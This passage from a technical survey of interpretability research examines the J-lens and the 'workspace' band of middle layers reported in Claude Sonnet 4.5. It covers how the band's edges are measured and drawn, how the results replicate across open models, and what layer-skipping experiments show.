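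Gurnee and colleagues also removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the residual stream on two-step questions. Removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the others, so it is probably closer to what later layers use. But the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network. They see this as an advantage, because the directions that best predict the output differ from those that best reveal the computation behind it.

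The comparison credited a lens if the concept appeared near the top of its list at any layer, so the scores don't show which lens is most reliable at a particular depth, which matters for locating a band. According to the review, the logit lens could catch up in late layers, where many intermediates are probably still present. The tests may therefore understate the J-lens's advantage in the layers where the choice of lens matters most.

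### The J-space

Each row of the matrix W_U Jₗ is a J-lens vector, the direction at layer l that corresponds to one vocabulary token. Because there are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, these vectors can span the whole space. When they do, any activation can be written as a combination of J-lens vectors, usually in many ways, so being able to write an activation this way doesn't distinguish it from any other.

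Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the number of vectors. They define the J-space as the set of activations that are weighted sums of at most k J-lens vectors, with no negative weights. They usually set k to 25 or less. An activation's J-space component is its best approximation within this set, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

In three dimensions with k = 1, the J-space is a set of rays from the origin, one per token. With k = 2, it also includes the flat wedge between each pair of rays. Adding points from two different wedges usually gives a point outside the J-space, so the J-space is not a vector space, despite its name. In the model's higher-dimensional space with k = 25, the wedges become 25-dimensional cones.

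The J-lens can only show single tokens from the model's vocabulary. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so the J-lens shows "black" and the reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues also built a lens for about 12,700 common words, using the average activation just before a model would produce each one. This lens showed "photosynthesis" where the J-lens showed "phot". But in early layers it sometimes jumped to the final answer, as the tuned lens does.

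### Six measurements of the band

Gurnee and colleagues measured 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and numbered them by depth from 0 to 100, so neighboring measurements are about four points apart. The measurement before L38 is at L33, and only two come after L92. The researchers confirmed their key results in Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

They name the three regions after parts of the brain's processing: "sensory" for the early layers, "workspace" for the band, and "motor" for the last few layers. Six measurements made with the J-lens support this division:

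| Measurement | Around L38 | Around L92 | Interpretation by Gurnee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between layers' J-lens vectors | An early block gives way to a long middle block | The middle block gives way to a small late block | Only the middle block can act as a workspace |
| Next-token accuracy | Ticks up from near zero, then climbs slowly | Jumps steeply | The workspace ends where readouts turn into the next token |
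| Excess kurtosis of the scores | Starts rising from near zero | Falls | Before the rise, the J-space has essentially no meaningful content |
| Persistence of the top token | Rises sharply from chance level | Falls back toward chance | The band holds abstract content that outlasts single tokens |
| Effective dimension of the J-lens vectors | Rises sharply from a low level | Rises again, but less | The vectors fan out, then take on the full dimension of the unembedding |
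| Occupancy | Rises from near zero to a plateau of about 25 | Not used to mark the end | Content appears at the onset, and capacity is limited |

**CKA** here compares layers by their J-lens vectors, one per vocabulary token, so a block is a run of layers that arrange the vocabulary in nearly the same way. Gurnee and colleagues reason about the middle block from the two outer ones. The last layer's vectors must encode predictions of the next token, while the first layer's vectors cannot mean much because the residual stream there holds little beyond the identity of the current token. They add that the transitions between blocks are more gradual in some models, sometimes with smaller blocks inside the large ones, and that sampling only some of the layers makes the edges look sharper than they are.

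**Next-token accuracy** is the share of positions at which the model's top prediction is among the first few tokens of the J-lens readout. One trial illustrates the jump in the late layers. Sonnet 4.5 was told to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the top token in the readout was "orange" over a range of layers. In the final layers, "edly" replaced it, which was the token the model was about to produce.

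Some rise at the end is unavoidable because less computation is left for the Jacobian to summarize as l approaches the last layer, so Jₗ approaches the identity and the readout becomes the model's own prediction. The method therefore guarantees a late region, and only its starting point and abruptness are findings. Gurnee and colleagues describe their judgment of the late boundary as somewhat post hoc, and they have no principled definition that separates workspace representations from motor ones. Next-token predictions also sometimes appear within the band.

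**Excess kurtosis.** For one activation, the J-lens produces a score for every token. If m is the mean of these scores and s their standard deviation, then

excess kurtosis = average of ((x − m)/s)⁴ − 3

The fourth power gives a few extreme scores much more weight than the rest, and subtracting 3 makes the value zero for a normal distribution.

If a vocabulary has 10,000 tokens whose scores are random draws from a standard normal distribution, the average fourth power is about 3, so the excess kurtosis is about 0. Setting ten of the scores, 0.1% of the vocabulary, to 12 raises the variance only from 1 to about 1.14. But each of the ten adds 12⁴ = 20,736 to the sum of fourth powers, while the other 9,990 together add about 30,000, so the average fourth power rises to about 23.7. Dividing by the square of the variance, about 1.31, gives 18, and subtracting 3 leaves an excess kurtosis of about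 15.

Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the kurtosis, so larger activations in later layers cannot by themselves explain the rise at L38. But high kurtosis doesn't mean that the top words make sense. Ten meaningless tokens that scored 12 on every input would also give a kurtosis of 15. Word frequency can also distort readouts. *J-Lens*, which reports a failed replication on GPT-2, found that a constant term in the final scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the log of token frequency. Subtracting the term changed the ranks drastically, but the logit lens still beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested.

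Gurnee and colleagues measured persistence, which is how often the readout's top token is still on top a few positions later. They compared this with the rate after shuffling the positions, because common tokens match by chance. For example, a token that tops 10% of all readouts would match itself in 1% of randomly chosen pairs. A prediction of the next word normally changes with every token, while a topic or a task lasts longer, so high persistence suggests that the readout is about a topic or a task.

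Content in the band can also disappear quickly when the subject changes. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of eight animals followed by eight colors, animal words filled the readout during the first half, but a single color word replaced most of them. A slow drift in the activations would not easily produce such a quick switch, so the persistence follows the meaning of the text.

**Effective dimension** is the fraction of the stream's dimensions needed to capture a given share of the variance across the J-lens vectors. It is unrelated to the intrinsic dimension of a cloud of activations, because the calculation uses no activations from the text under study. In the early layers, the vectors for the whole vocabulary lie mostly in a small subspace, so the lens misses almost everything in an activation that lies outside it. This affects the other five measurements.

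Occupancy is the number of J-lens vectors active in an activation. To measure it, Gurnee and colleagues approximated the activation with more and more of these vectors, stopping when adding another improved the approximation less than it did with a control set of random directions of the same size. The median count was near zero through the first third of the network and about 25 within the band.

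These 25 vectors explain little of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues compared the variance explained by the vectors and by the random control at five layers within the band, and the difference never exceeded 10%. The onset at L38 is therefore a large change in the J-space, which accounts for a small part of the stream. The rest of the stream could change at other depths without affecting occupancy. The J-space may still matter a great deal to the output despite its small share of the variance.

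The 25 vectors amount to fewer than 25 separate ideas, because some of them correspond to related words. After reading only the word "shark", Sonnet 4.5 had "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean" in its readout. When it read lists of unrelated words, about six of the words it had seen so far were present at any one point, counting a word if it appeared at any layer of the band. Only one or two were present at a single layer.

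The computation outside the J-space is mostly routine. Gurnee and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of recurring directions from a model's activations, and measured how sharply each direction's J-lens scores peaked, using excess kurtosis. A direction for numeric limits had a kurtosis of 20.9, and its top tokens were variants of "limit" in several languages. A direction for the loop variable in a countdown loop had a kurtosis of 0.3, and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation had 0.5. The share of directions with high kurtosis began to rise near the onset and peaked at about 15% of the dictionary, not counting directions that trigger the next word.

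### Whether the early layers are silent or the lens is blind

Gurnee and colleagues raise two possible explanations for the near-absence of readable content before L38. The early stream may hold nothing that both affects the output and could be turned into words by a linear map. Or the content may be there in a form the J-lens misses, in which case part of the true workspace could start earlier.

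This second possibility is a serious one because the J-lens averages over contexts. Suppose a direction at L20 raises the score of "river" in text about geography and lowers it by the same amount in text about finance. The model uses the direction in both cases, but the effects cancel in the average Jacobian, so neither appears in the J-lens readout. An effect has more opportunities to depend on context when there are more layers between the activation and the output, which would make the earliest layers the hardest to read.

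The six measurements that change at the same depth all depend on Jₗ, so they are not six independent confirmations of an onset there. Suppose activations before L38 held clear concepts, but Jₗ collapsed onto a few directions unrelated to them. The J-lens vectors would have a low effective dimension, and they would be arranged differently from later ones, which would create an early block in the CKA matrix. The top tokens would match neither the next token nor one another, so accuracy and persistence would be low. If no token stood out from the rest, kurtosis would be near zero. Occupancy would also be near zero, because the J-lens vectors would approximate activations no better than random directions. All six measurements would change at L38, even though the only change in the model would be how well one averaged matrix summarized the layers ahead.

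The sparse-autoencoder result has the same problem. The autoencoder learned its directions without the J-lens, but the J-lens decided which of them counted.

Agreement among the six does rule out smaller errors. For example, a few stray tokens could inflate kurtosis, but they would not raise the effective dimension of the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues also tried versions of the J-lens that held attention patterns fixed, used only future positions, or replaced means with medians, and found fairly consistent results. Ten prompts were enough to beat the other two lenses, and adding more brought modest gains, so a shortage of data is probably not the main problem. But every version still combined Jacobians across contexts, so none of them rules out cancellation.

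Comparing different lenses layer by layer reveals more. From L0 to L33, no two of the three lenses gave the same top tokens, and the J-lens vectors were nearly at right angles to the others. From about L38 to L58, the J-lens showed intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly missed. The similarity between their vectors rose from near zero to around 0.7 over these layers, but their top tokens still rarely matched. The logit lens began to show useful intermediate concepts at about L62, and in the last few layers all three lenses converged on the next token.

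A researcher who had only the logit lens would therefore have placed the onset near L60. The J-lens places it about 20 points earlier in the same model, and a better lens could change the estimate again.

*R-Lens* attempts such an improvement. It keeps the J-lens formula but changes the backward pass to reduce the build-up of errors, using ideas from layerwise relevance propagation, a method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. It surfaces intermediate concepts more consistently than the J-lens and detects some that the J-lens misses. *U-Space* (2026), which studies when and why uncertainty arises in language models, describes R-Lens as reading earlier layers more cleanly. This makes it more likely that the J-lens is at least partly responsible for the lack of meaningful readouts in early layers. However, moving the onset earlier would also require evidence that the directions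 identified by the early readouts affect the output.

Researchers who need only one good layer can partly avoid this problem. Before running any experiments, *U-Space* chose to take its readouts from the layer two-thirds of the way through each model (layer 40 of 60, 42 of 64, or 27 of 40). This layer is far enough inside the band that moving either edge by ten percentage points would not change the choice.

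Gurnee and colleagues report two results that support the location of the band's onset without using the J-lens. In one, activations for deliberately ambiguous inputs start to settle on a single interpretation at around L38. The other uses only the model's weights. Each MLP neuron writes to the residual stream along a fixed direction, and Gurnee and colleagues measured how unevenly the attention heads in the next layer respond to that direction. A very uneven response suggests that a few heads are specialized for it. Unevenness was moderately higher than for random directions at the band's onset and returned to the random level shortly afterward.

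The weight calculation doesn't use any lens, so a failure of the J-lens cannot explain the bump. But the bump is modest, and although it marks a change near L38, it doesn't show that earlier layers lack readable concepts. Neither result is evidence about where the band ends, so the case for L92 still depends on the readouts turning into the next token.

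## Drawing the edges of the band and comparing models

A layer profile is a curve with no marked edges, so a researcher has to decide which layers count as the band's onset and end. Gurnee and colleagues chose approximate edges of L38 and L92 by looking for depths where several curves turned. More explicit rules exist, but they can give different edges for the same curve.

### Three rules, three bands

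Here is an invented profile for a 12-layer model. The values could be any statistic, such as the excess kurtosis of a lens's scores.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

The simplest rule is a threshold. If the band includes every layer with at least half the maximum value, the cutoff is 5 and the band runs from layer 4 to layer 11. Raising the cutoff to 7 shrinks it to layers 6 to 10. Because this kind of threshold is set relative to the maximum, one unusual layer at the peak can move both edges.

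Another rule starts the band after the largest rise from one layer to the next and ends it before the largest fall. The largest rise is from 1 to 4, between layers 2 and 3, and the largest fall is from 10 to 7, between layers 9 and 10, so the band runs from layer 3 to layer 9. This rule needs no cutoff, but it relies on just two steps in the curve, and noise in a single layer can produce a large step.

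Change-point detection uses all 12 values. A common version divides the layers into three runs, replaces the values in each run with their average, and picks the division with the smallest total squared error. Here the best division is layers 1 to 4, 5 to 10, and 11 to 12, with averages of 2.75, 8.33 and 5 and an error of 28.1. The band is the middle run, layers 5 to 10. But a band from 5 to 9 or from 6 to 9 has an error of 28.6, so the evidence for 5 to 10 over either alternative is weak.

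The three rules put the onset between 25% and 42% depth, and only layers 5 to 9 are in all three bands. Claims about the band therefore apply to layer 7 under any of the rules, but whether they apply to layer 4 depends on which rule is used.

Change-point detection also finds as many runs as the researcher requests, even when the values have no clear boundaries. If the values rose steadily from 1 to 12 and the researcher requested three runs, the method would split them into groups of four layers and report a band from layer 5 to layer 8. Some versions penalize each extra run, but then the researcher has to choose the penalty.

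Clustering a CKA matrix involves a similar choice. An algorithm can start with each layer in its own group, then repeatedly merge the two most similar neighboring groups until a chosen number remains. If that number is three, it will return an early, a middle and a late group whether or not the model has three distinct regions.

Even a real block in a CKA matrix of activations may have a simple cause. *Similarity of neural networks representations* (2026) rewrites the CKA between layers i and j in terms of the updates that the layers between them add. After centering, let X be the stream at layer i and S the sum of those updates, so that the stream at layer j is X + S. With A = XᵀX, B = XᵀS and C = SᵀS, the formula becomes

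CKA = ‖A + B‖² / (‖A‖ · ‖A + B + Bᵀ + C‖)

Suppose that each activation is a single number and the updates are uncorrelated with it. If the updates vary a tenth as much as the stream does, CKA is 0.99. If they vary equally, CKA is 0.5. A bright block can therefore mean that its layers add little compared with what the stream already contains. The page calls the middle block a "central reasoning plateau", but nothing in the formula measures reasoning. (The formula also doesn't apply to the matrix from Gurnee and colleagues, which compares J-lens vectors instead of activations.)

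Someone judging edges by eye can consider several curves together and disregard an obvious outlier. But nobody else can repeat the judgment exactly, and a person who expects three regions is more likely to see three regions.

### Why edges look sharper than they are

Gurnee and colleagues warn that measuring only some of the layers makes the blocks look sharper than they are. For example, if a statistic in a 100-layer model rises by two units per layer, from 0 at layer 33 to 10 at layer 38, a researcher who measures only those two layers will see a single jump of 10.

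Sampling also limits how precisely anyone can place an edge. With 25 evenly spaced measurements, the band could start anywhere from L33 to L38 and end anywhere from L92 to L96. In a 64-layer model, those ranges are layers 21 to 24 and 59 to 61.

The experiment with ambiguous inputs supports the onset without relying on the J-lens, and it shows how gradual the change can be. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' starting vectors. They varied the blend from entirely one country to entirely the other, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the activation had moved along the line between its values for the two unblended countries.

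In early layers, the activation changed roughly in proportion to the blend. From about L38, it stayed near one country or the other and switched abruptly at some point in the blend. To measure this abruptness, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how much the blend had to change for the activation to go from 10% to 90% of the way along the line. This width fell steeply from about L21 to L42. Depending on the rule, a researcher could put the onset at L21, where the narrowing begins, at L42, where it is nearly complete, or in between.

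Where the transition appears also depends on which part of the activation is examined. When the blend was at its most ambiguous, the part in the J-space had clearly settled on one country in most trials by about halfway through the network. The rest of the activation was often still near the midpoint between the two countries at that depth, and settled only around the middle of the band. L38 is a reasonable label for this transition, but the model doesn't switch all at once at that layer.

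Shading the band on a graph can make its edges look more convincing than the data justify. Several figures in *Verbalizable Representations* shade the workspace layers, which is useful for comparing results. But the shading draws attention to changes near L38 and L92, and away from changes of a similar size elsewhere. Plotting the same curve without shading, with a point for every layer, would let readers judge the edges from the data.

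### What other models show

The public review that Anthropic requested includes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. The reviewer worked on it with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They fitted a J-lens to 25 sequences of 128 tokens, mostly from the Pile, a large public text collection. They skipped the first four tokens of each sequence because those tokens had unusually large activations.

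Their CKA matrix had somewhat similar squares, but the boundaries were less clean. To the reviewer, the workspace looked like two or three partly overlapping bands, making four or five in all. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* nevertheless treats this as a replication of the general pattern. The result supports a division into early, middle and late layers, but gives less support to a single uniform workspace. If the middle contains several bands, an average over L38 to L92 could combine layers that do different things.

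The results for Qwen 3.6 27B may differ from Claude's because Qwen is a different and weaker model, as the review points out. They may also differ because the Qwen matrix includes every layer, so it shows intermediate stages that a sample of 25 skips. To test this, one could keep only 25 evenly spaced layers of the Qwen matrix and see whether the extra bands disappear.

An informal, unfinished analysis of the base version of Gemma-4-31B found a pattern closer to Claude's. The model's CKA matrix had an early block, a middle block and a very short block at the end. The boundary between the early and middle blocks was at layer 25, about 42% of the way through the model's 60 layers. The analysis compared the directions each layer reads from as well as the words it promotes, and found mostly the same blocks except in the earliest layers.

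Elie Bakouch's *J-space, open models* reports measurements from six open models. The results should be read with more caution than the other replications. Bakouch describes everything except his introductory note as "vibe coded". An AI agent suggested some of the experiments, ran them almost autonomously and wrote the article with his feedback. He says he isn't an expert in the field but spent time understanding the results. The data are public, so others can check them.

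The CKA matrix for one of these models, qwen3-1.7b, again has three blocks, the middle one long. Bakouch also measured how much a small change in the residual stream at one position affects the output at later positions. At the next token, at most a quarter of the immediate effect remained, and for changes in the deepest layers only 3% to 6% remained. In all six models, this share dropped abruptly at 60% to 70% of depth, which the article identifies as the end of the band.

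Some decline is inevitable, because a change near the end of the network has few attention steps left to carry it to later tokens, and a change after the last layer has none. The abrupt drop is still informative, because the architecture only guarantees that the effect reaches zero by the end.

If this drop marks the end of the band, the band ends more than 20 percentage points earlier than in Claude. The models may differ, or the gap may come from how the end was measured. Gurnee and colleagues put the end where the lens starts to show the next token, while Bakouch's drop occurs where layers lose much of their influence on later tokens. A model could reach these two points at different depths, so the comparison needs both measurements on the same model.

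### How lens settings move the profile

The Gemma analysis shows that a seemingly minor choice, whether to include the gains from the model's final normalization, can change the whole CKA matrix. Gains are learned factors, one for each number in the stream, that the model multiplies by before the unembedding. In Gemma-4-31B, some gains shrink their numbers about 30 times more than others do. The familiar blocks did not appear when the analysis left the gains out. Including the gains restored the blocks, as did removing the eight most extreme dimensions.

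Suppose a small change at layer 20 moves two numbers in the final stream by 30 and 1, and their gains are 1/30 and 1. After the gains are applied, both have moved by 1 and matter equally to the scores. Before that, the first number accounts for 99.9% of the change's squared length, so a similarity score that omits the gains would depend almost entirely on the first number. The formula for J-lens vectors, W_U Jₗ, leaves out the normalization step, so anyone applying it to a new model has to decide whether to include the gains in W_U.

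Gemma's early block may not be real, according to the same analysis. The strongest directions in early layers each added a little probability to a huge number of tokens, many of which never appeared in a test corpus. Ordinary CKA gives such tokens as much weight as common words. The analysis attributes the similarity among early layers to this way of measuring influence. It predicts the same for Claude but could not test that. If so, a middle block could still start at layer 25 without the earlier layers forming a block of their own.

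The number of prompts seems to matter less. Bakouch reports a CKA of about 0.997 between two independent fits of the same model, which suggests that the choice of prompts has little effect on the geometry. Replications use so few prompts because each prompt requires one backward pass for every number in the residual stream. Qwen 3.6 27B has 5,120 of these, so it needs 128,000 passes for 25 prompts and 5.12 million for 1,000, although computers can process many at once.

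The J-lens is an average over text, so changing the kind of text is a larger change than drawing new prompts from the same source. Bakouch warns that every result changes with the text used for fitting. Gurnee and colleagues tried leaving out the first several tokens of each sequence, as well as positions where the next token was punctuation or another symbol, and saw no meaningful improvement. But they counted a concept as found if it appeared at any layer, so a lens could keep the same score while its onset moved by ten points. To measure how stable an edge is, a researcher would have to fit lenses to different kinds of text, such as code and conversation, and apply the same edge rule to each.

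Longer sequences changed the height of the profile much more than its late edge. In 128-token sequences, the influence of the middle layers seemed to fade little between 12 and 96 tokens later. But only the first 32 or so tokens of such a sequence have a token 96 positions after them, and these early positions may be unusual. When Bakouch's experiments used 4,096-token sequences, the ratio of the effect at 96 tokens to the effect at 12 tokens fell from 0.56 to 0.26 in the Qwen model. The drop at the end of the band was still a factor of 2.3 to 2.4 at every distance from 2 to 4,095 tokens.

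The choice of target layer can also move the late edge, because the averaged Jacobian becomes the identity matrix at that layer. Many replications follow Gurnee and colleagues in targeting the second-to-last layer, so their curves end one layer earlier than they would if they targeted the last. In a 32-layer model, one layer is about three percentage points of depth.

### Carrying a band to another model

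Researchers often transfer a band by relative depth, which means keeping the percentages and recalculating the layer numbers. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of fitted lenses for eight open models, covers models with very different numbers of layers. Applying Claude's band to six of them gives these layers:

| Model | Design | Layers | L38 to L92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Dense | 32 | 12 to 29 |
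| Gemma 3 27B | Dense | 62 | 24 to 57 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Dense | 64 | 24 to 59 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Mixture-of-experts | 40 | 15 to 37 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Mixture-of-experts | 48 | 18 to 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Mixture-of-experts | 43 | 16 to 40 |

These layer numbers are only conversions, so they don't imply that anyone has found a band there. The conversion assumes that models go through the same stages in the same order and use the same share of their layers for each.

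Some evidence supports this assumption. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, studied which texts have similar activations at each layer of 24 open models. These nearest-neighbor relationships tended to change from layer to layer within a model, but were roughly the same at corresponding layers of different models. Relative depth is therefore a good first guess, but the agreement is too rough to place an edge within two or three layers, and similar activations don't guarantee that a band begins or ends at the same point.

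Comparing J-lens vectors across models requires more care, because models use different internal coordinates. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that if the coordinates at a layer were changed and the later weights adjusted to compensate, the model would produce the same outputs but have different J-lens vectors. CKA avoids only part of this problem, because stretching some directions more than others can still lower the score.

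In Bakouch's experiments, layers at matched depths in different models had CKA scores of about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with 0.997 for two fits of the same model. Corresponding layers are therefore similar but not interchangeable. A researcher with access to both models could avoid assuming that the band's edges fall at the same percentage of depth in each. They could compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other, then transfer each edge to the layer that matches it best.

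Comparing models by relative depth should fail when a stage needs a fixed number of layers rather than a fixed share. Suppose every model needs 12 layers to interpret its input and 5 to choose the next token. The middle stage would run from 38% to 84% of the depth in a 32-layer model, but from 19% to 92% in a 64-layer model. Transferring the percentages from one model to the other would put both edges in the wrong place.

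The number of layers is also a poor guide to a model's size or computation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has about 280 billion parameters but only 43 layers, while the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B has 64. Mixture-of-experts models also complicate comparisons, because the average Jacobian combines the effects of many routes through the experts, some of which may cancel. The R-lens versions for two of these models freeze the choice of experts during the backward pass and multiply one expert's gradient by 4, because those settings gave the best readouts in tests. Differences between their profiles and those of dense models could therefore come partly from the lens.

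Comparisons with small models also need caution. In a 12-layer model, moving an edge by one layer shifts it by about eight percentage points of depth, so an edge given as a percentage can look more precise than it is. Small models may also do less of the multi-step reasoning that the workspace is supposed to support. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether smaller models have a smaller workspace, a less reliable one or none at all. Neuronpedia, which hosts J-lenses for 36 open models, reports that swapping concepts in smaller models easily pushed the output too far and worked better with fewer layers selected. A band copied from a large model could therefore be too wide for a small one.

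Relative depth isn't well defined for some architectures. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, so one set of weights operates at several depths. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) investigates whether the workspace band still exists in such models. Before comparing a looped model with Claude, a researcher has to decide whether depth means a position in the set of weights or the number of steps the model has completed.

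Reusing a layer depth from another model can also make a failed replication hard to interpret. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* tried to reproduce results on whether Claude can notice concepts that researchers have inserted into its activations. It tested two concepts at layer 84 of 126, two-thirds of the way through, to match the depth used with Claude. A negative result at that layer could mean that Llama lacks the ability, or that the effect is strongest at another layer. Repeating the test at layers throughout the network would distinguish the two.

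## Testing the band by skipping, moving and repeating layers

Layer profiles and lens readouts do not show whether a model needs the layers in a band. One way to test this is to skip a whole layer, move it to a different place in the order, or run it twice. These interventions need no lens or probe, so flaws in the J-lens cannot affect them. But the output can change for several reasons, only some of which are evidence about where the computation normally happens.

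### How to skip a layer

A researcher first runs a prompt through the model normally and records every layer's update. The researcher then runs the prompt again with one layer's update set to zero, so the residual stream passes through that layer unchanged. The later layers run as usual, but their input lacks what the skipped layer would have added.

The researcher can compare the two runs at the output, by measuring how much the next-token probabilities change, or inside the model, by measuring how much each later layer changes what it adds. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* does both. If Δₗ is the update of a later layer in the normal run and Δ′ₗ is its update in the second run, then

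relative change = ‖Δₗ − Δ′ₗ‖ / ‖Δₗ‖

Suppose a later layer normally adds (3, 4), which has length 5, and adds (3, 1) after the skip. The difference has length 3, so the relative change is 0.6. The paper keeps the largest value over all tokens and prompts, because some layers may be needed only occasionally. A single unusual token can therefore make a layer look influential. A low value is more informative, because it means no token in the sample produced a large change.

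Skipping a layer at every token mixes its effect on the prediction at each token with its effect on predictions at later tokens. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", what a layer adds at "webs" can help predict the next word, "is". It can also help predict the word after "is", if attention in a later layer brings it there. To isolate the effect on later tokens, the paper picks a random position, skips the layer only up to that position, and measures the effect only at the positions after it.

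### Deleting and swapping layers in older models

Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and tested them on a million tokens of text. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and those with more layers kept more. Swapping two adjacent layers in the middle of the network did less harm than deleting one, so the order of neighboring layers seems to matter less than having both.

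The first layer was the clear exception, since without it the models spread their predictions thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is more robust because its training randomly switched off parts of the network, which encourages redundancy, and because each of its layers has fewer parameters.

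They combined these results with other measurements to propose four stages of inference:

| Stage | Approximate position | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combine neighboring tokens into words and names | Deletion is catastrophic, and attention favors nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about halfway | Build features that depend on context | Probes improve and patching has strong effects, but the logit lens shows little progress toward the next token |
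| Prediction ensembling | From about halfway | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Remove features that add noise to the prediction | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The skipping experiments support the beginning and end of this scheme better than the middle, because skipping a single layer does the least damage in the middle of the network. The evidence for feature engineering comes from probes and patching instead. Lad and colleagues also warn that the stages overlap and that the model may process some kinds of token differently.

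A 2025 version of the paper keeps the four stages and again finds that early and final layers are the most sensitive, according to the summary in *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026).

### Effects on the current token and on later ones

In a larger and newer model, the effect of skipping a layer changes near the middle. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* skipped each of the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school math word problems from GSM8K. Skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed the updates of later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but altered the final probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The paper concludes that the late layers make important adjustments to the prediction, mostly independently of one another.

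In the experiment, the second half of the network had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. At about the same depth where this effect drops, the logit lens starts to approach the final prediction. The updates also become much smaller relative to the stream, and switch from mostly opposing what it already contains to mostly reinforcing it.

Either the smaller updates or the small number of attention steps after a late layer could account for much of the drop in influence. Dividing each layer's effect by the size of its update would show whether the late updates have less effect for their size or are just small.

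These results could be consistent with a workspace that runs to L92, even though skipping a layer at L60 or L80 has little effect on later tokens, because skipping a layer removes only what that layer writes. Suppose layer 30 of an 80-layer model writes "spider" to the residual stream and a later token reads it through attention at layer 60. Skipping layer 60 at the earlier token leaves "spider" in the stream, so the later token can still read it. A band could therefore carry important content up to L92 even if the layers after L50 add little that later tokens need.

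Another experiment in the same paper is harder to reconcile with a late workspace. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it replaced the entire activation at one token and layer with an average activation, which erases the information held there. Doing this in the second half of the network had minimal effect on the answers to an arithmetic question and a two-step question, so the necessary information had apparently reached later tokens by mid-depth. But the figures cover only those two kinds of prompt, and erasing one token at a time would miss any information the model also stores at another token.

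The paper also tested whether harder questions use more layers. It gave each question a depth score, the average layer number weighted by how strongly each layer affects later tokens. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of math problems or with the number of steps in factual questions. In the arithmetic example in Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, 21, 42 and 49 appeared at successively greater depths. One possible reason for the difference is that the depth score counts only effects on later tokens, so it largely misses the computation if a model works through every step at the last token of the prompt.

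Protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, show a similar divide. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) applied the skipping method to 26 models from seven families. Many of these models fill in masked tokens using the context on both sides, so they have no later tokens in the usual sense. For these, the researchers masked 15% of the tokens in each sequence, skipped the layer at a random subset of positions, and measured the effect at the masked positions where they had not skipped it.

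In most families, skipping early layers changed the later computation more than skipping late layers did. In ESM2, the difference was visible at 35 million parameters and clear from 150 million. At 15 billion, most layers in the second half had little effect on the layers after them. Layers with weak effects also had high CKA with one another, but small updates produce both results, so this is weaker confirmation than it may seem. Siji and colleagues also tested how well each layer's representation predicted the effects of mutations, and found that the useful signal often formed in the intermediate to later layers. The layers that most influence later computation are therefore not always the easiest to predict from.

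Two exceptions show that stacking layers doesn't automatically produce the pattern. In ESM3, which was trained on protein structure and function as well as sequence, the weakest effects were mainly in the earliest layers. In ProGen3, a mixture-of-experts model, the divide was not sharper in larger versions.

### What a large or small effect can mean

Skipping a layer can have a large effect even if the layer wasn't computing anything about the text. Each layer was trained on residual streams that contained all the earlier updates, so skipping one gives later layers a stream unlike any in training. For example, skipping the layer that creates the first token's massive activation could disrupt attention in later layers and damage the output, even if that layer added nothing about the prompt's meaning.

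One remedy is to replace the layer's update with its average over many texts. This keeps whatever the layer adds regardless of the input and removes only what varies with the input. Lad and colleagues instead replaced the update with zero, to keep their deletions comparable with their swaps, so some of the damage they measured may come from losing the constant part.

The first layer is a special case, which Lad and colleagues think of as an extension of the step that looks up each token's starting vector. Without it, the remaining layers receive input they cannot use. Evidence for this comes from six models that make predictions from tables of data, such as whether a patient has a disease given a table of earlier patients. Balef and colleagues skipped, repeated and swapped layers in these models, using 49 classification tasks. Skipping an early layer usually did the most damage. But two of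 the models, TabICL and LimiX-2M, depended less on their first layers, and both process the data more thoroughly before it reaches those layers. In most of the others, the early layers seem to be essential because they convert the input, so the damage from skipping them is weak evidence of where the model works out the answer.

Small effects are just as ambiguous. Suppose layers 30 and 31 each add 5 to the score of the right answer, and the best wrong answer has a score of 4. The right answer wins 10 to 4. If a researcher deletes only one of the layers, the right answer still wins 5 to 4, so neither layer appears to matter. If the researcher deletes both, the wrong answer wins 4 to 0.

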